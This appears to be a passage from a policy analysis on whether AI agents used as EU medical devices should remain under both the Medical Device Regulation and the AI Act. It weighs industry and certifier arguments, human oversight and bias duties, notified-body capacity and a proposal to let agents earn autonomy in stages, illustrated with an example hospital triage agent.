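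- **Certificates.** The five-year limit would go, and notified bodies would carry out periodic reviews instead of renewals.
- **In-house devices.** A hospital could transfer its own agent to another hospital if public health, patient health or patient safety justified it. When an equivalent product came onto the market, the hospital would get a long transition period before its exemption ended.
- **Incident reports.** The limit would rise from 15 to 30 days, except for public health threats, deaths and serious deteriorations in health. A missed tumour that leads to emergency surgery would still fall under the shorter limits.

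The university hospital could therefore legally share its referral agent with the district hospital next door if it could show that doing so would make patients there safer or healthier.

### The case for one rulebook

MedTech Europe, which represents device manufacturers, and DIGITALEUROPE, which represents technology companies, want AI requirements for devices to appear only in the MDR. So do the Commission's health department and Oliver Schenk, the member of the European Parliament (MEP) steering the reform through Parliament. Manufacturers have an interest in this outcome because they pay for the assessments.

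According to another issue of MedTech Europe's newsletter, the association has held from the beginning that AI requirements should be part of device law, so that obligations do not overlap and standards stay high. Its *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* defends Parliament's March position on the same ground. It argues that human oversight, data governance, logging and the other safeguards would remain, and that notified bodies already specialising in devices would check them.

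The example agent supports part of this argument. Having two definitions of a significant change makes it harder to replace an outdated model, even when the new one misses fewer urgent referrals. A triage agent that ranks letters more accurately than today's practice could also be kept off the market if no notified body is designated to check it against the AI Act in August 2028. Patients would then wait longer for reasons unrelated to the agent's safety.

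This would affect small companies most, because they are less able to pay staff while they wait for a certificate. The European Commission counts more than 38,000 medical technology companies in Europe, about 90% of them small or medium-sized. Supporters can also point to machinery, which lawmakers have already moved to Section B for much the same reasons.

### The case for keeping both laws

The TÜV-Verband and the TIC Council, an international association of testing, inspection and certification companies, want devices to stay under both laws. Their members sell assessments, so they have a financial interest too, and the Commission notes that most notified bodies are private and for-profit. Health Action International, a non-profit that works on access to medicines, and the MEP Tiemo Wölken also want devices to stay under both laws, and neither sells assessments.

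As EU health ministers began a meeting on 30 September 2026, TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned against a "sector exit" from AI rules for medical devices alongside the MDR reform. The association asked how politicians could call for AI tests while deleting AI rules.

If medical devices were removed from the AI Act's requirements without replacement rules, software that ranks job applicants would have to meet stricter AI rules than an agent that ranks patients with possible cancer. The same reform would reduce outside checks. For class IIa and most class IIb devices, the notified body would read the documentation of one representative device per group or category, and would no longer routinely review this documentation after certification. An agent that is its company's only product would still get a full first review, but later checks would become lighter at the same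 time as the AI Act's requirements stopped applying.

The evidence for the change is also thin. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered one neither necessary nor appropriate given the timing. Its estimate of more than €3 billion in yearly savings covers the simplification measures as a whole, so it does not show what taking medical devices out of the AI Act would save. Of the 427 responses to its call for evidence on the reform, 260 came from companies and business associations, 36 from non-governmental organisations and one from a consumer organisation. The companies may be right about their costs, but the responses are a poor guide to what patients would lose.

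### Whether the MDR covers bias and human oversight

A Commission official told MEPs that the MDR does not cover bias or human oversight. The MDR does lack explicit duties on either, though it addresses some of the same problems indirectly.

The MDR addresses bias where poor performance for one group endangers that group's health. Under the MDR alone, a notified body could therefore object if the agent missed urgent letters more often when doctors wrote in a second language, but it would have little basis to object if the agent gave patients with foreign names the least convenient appointments.

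A manufacturer that counts a doctor's review as a risk control must show under the MDR that the review works, but the MDR does not require it to use that control. A manufacturer with very good accuracy figures might therefore argue that its agent needs no reviewer, whereas the AI Act requires human oversight however accurate the agent is.

If the MDR protects patients equally well on these points, the Commission could already limit the matching AI Act duties under Article 2(13) while devices stay in Section A. If it does not, moving them out would leave a gap in protection. Supporters of the move have a better argument about procedure, because Article 2(13) cannot remove the second designation or the separate incident rules.

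### Whether later rules can replace the ones in the AI Act

MedTech Europe's assurance that the safeguards would remain holds only if someone writes them into device law. The European Union made the equivalent step compulsory for machinery. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery law that reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act and the Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring and incidents. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028, and one reason stated in the amendment is to avoid a legal gap.

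The MDR proposal is much weaker. Under its recital 23, the Commission "may" set AI requirements "where needed", taking Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act into account. The recital sets no deadline and does not mention the Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring or incidents.

Delegated acts can supplement or amend only the non-essential elements of a law. Technical rules on logging or robustness would probably fit within the MDR's aim of safe devices. A duty to look for discrimination that does not harm health would be harder to justify. A duty on hospitals to assign trained people to oversee the AI would be too, because the MDR mainly regulates the product and its manufacturer.

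Still, delegated acts could suit clinical agents better than the AI Act's general wording. The Commission could, for example, specify how to report missed urgent cases for each patient group, and update the rule faster than Parliament and the member states could amend a statute. Lawmakers could also close the gap fairly easily by copying the machinery model, requiring the Commission to act by a fixed date, and delaying the move to Section B until the new rules apply. If the final text includes none of these measures, its supporters cannot credibly promise that the safeguards will stay.

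### Whether an exemption would free notified bodies

If medical devices moved to Section B, notified bodies would no longer check each AI device against the AI Act, and they would not need a separate designation by January 2028.

Notified bodies would still need the same assessors, however. Under recital 23, bodies that assess high-risk AI devices should also meet the AI-related requirements for notified bodies in Article 31 of the AI Act. The MDR assessment alone also requires someone who understands how a language model fails, so deleting Articles 8 to 15 would not make such assessors less scarce.

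Other parts of the reform would probably free more capacity. Ending renewals would spare notified bodies much of the work on the roughly 3,600 certificates due in the year to October 2028, if the reform applies in time. They would save more work by auditing remotely and by doing surveillance audits every two years for manufacturers without safety problems. None of these measures depends on the AI Act, so lawmakers could adopt them all and still leave devices in Section A.

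### The Dresden proposal to qualify agents like doctors

Researchers at TU Dresden, including Jakob Kather, who led the work on MIRA, argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that device law itself does not fit AI agents. It was made for products that do a defined job and stay largely the same after approval, while an agent can take on many tasks, acts with some autonomy and may change over time. If the researchers are right, neither list would solve this problem, and a move to Section B would leave agents under device law alone.

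They propose that in the short term, authorities could choose not to enforce some device requirements, or treat certain systems as outside device law. In the medium term, manufacturers could opt for alternative approval routes in which regulators rely more on data from real use. In the long term, regulators could treat agents somewhat like medical professionals, who first train under supervision. An agent would gain autonomy only after it had performed safely in a structured process.

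The short-term proposals would be difficult to use in the EU. National authorities enforce the MDR, so they would all have to relax enforcement in the same way. A competitor could still go to court, as happened with the dermatology app in Hamburg. Treating some agents as non-devices would help with minor administrative tasks but hardly with triage, where wrongly classing a case as "routine" can be fatal.

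Alternative routes that rely on data from real use move some of the risk to the first patients. The data would also have to show errors quickly, but missed referrals are often discovered only months later.

Professional qualification is the most interesting of these ideas, because it matches how hospitals already treat junior doctors. At first, a doctor could approve every blood test the example agent orders. If the agent performed well, its orders could go through after a short delay in which a doctor could cancel them, and later doctors could check only a sample. A doctor would still approve every scan. The agent would earn autonomy separately for each function, so a good record in booking would not count towards triage.

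But a hospital learns less from examining an agent than from examining a doctor. After an agent passes, a new model or one added sentence in the prompt can change its behaviour overnight, which doesn't happen to a doctor. Copies of one agent can also misjudge referral letters in the same way in every hospital that uses it, whereas a doctor's errors harm that doctor's own patients. And while a doctor can lose a licence, the manufacturer has to answer for an agent, which leads back to something like product law.

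Collecting enough cases to test an agent can also take a long time. Suppose an agent must show, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than 1% of urgent referrals. It would have to rank about 300 of them without a miss, which takes six weeks at the 50 urgent referrals a week in the earlier example. If a tenth of them come from doctors writing in a second language, showing the same for that group takes 60 weeks. If the model supplier switches off old versions after six months, the agent would have to start again long before it qualified for that group. Several hospitals could pool their results, or a clinician could keep handling those referrals.

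A modest version of the idea might fit within the reformed MDR. The manufacturer and the notified body could agree in a change plan which results would allow a delay to replace approval before each order, and which would make approval required again. The patient would keep the protection of a certificate while the agent was given more freedom.

### What each outcome would mean for the example agent

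The table assumes that the clinical functions are devices in class IIa or above.

| | Section A, with limits under Article 2(13) | Section B, no AI rules in the MDR yet | Section B, AI rules added to the MDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking by levels that staff set, as a separate product | No high-risk rules | No high-risk rules | No high-risk rules |
| Ranking outpatient referrals | Both laws, with some AI Act duties reduced | MDR | MDR with AI requirements |
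| Ranking emergency patients | Both laws, probably from 2 December 2027 | MDR, and possibly Annex III | MDR with AI requirements, and possibly Annex III |
| Choosing and ordering tests | Both laws, with some AI Act duties reduced | MDR | MDR with AI requirements |
| Hospital's duties under Article 26 | Apply to high-risk functions | Fall away, unless Annex III still applies | Probably fall away, on the same condition |

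A public hospital's referral ranking raises the same doubt as emergency triage if it also counts as deciding access to care under point 5(a) of Annex III. For booking, the only change would be in the duty to tell patients that they are talking to AI. A telephone booking agent sold separately would still have this duty, but a certified triage agent in Section B might not.

Hospitals would notice less difference than the table suggests, because the radiation directive and the GDPR would still require human decisions on scans and most referrals. The change would matter most for blood tests within a signed protocol, where the hospital's duty to provide trained overseers comes mainly from the AI Act. Without the Act, the hospital would follow the manufacturer's instructions and any national law that applies.

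### What to prepare now

Test results for each patient group, the test of the human reviewers and detailed logs are useful whichever text lawmakers adopt. The contract with the model supplier would matter more if Article 25(4) stopped applying, because the manufacturer would then rely mainly on it for information and access to the model. The reform could also turn the plan for changing the model into a formal agreement with the notified body.

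The manufacturer should keep the material that only the AI Act requires in a separate part of the technical documentation. It could then remove that part if devices leave the Act, or adapt it if the same requirements reappear in the MDR. It can also ask its notified body to price the AI Act assessment separately and drop the charge if the law changes before the work begins.

Manufacturers of AI agents for outpatient triage and test ordering can reasonably put off the purely formal AI Act documents until mid-2027, when the delegated acts and the MDR reform may both be clearer. Manufacturers of emergency triage agents have to work now as if both laws will apply, because the rules for those agents probably start on 2 December 2027 and a new certificate usually takes more than a year.
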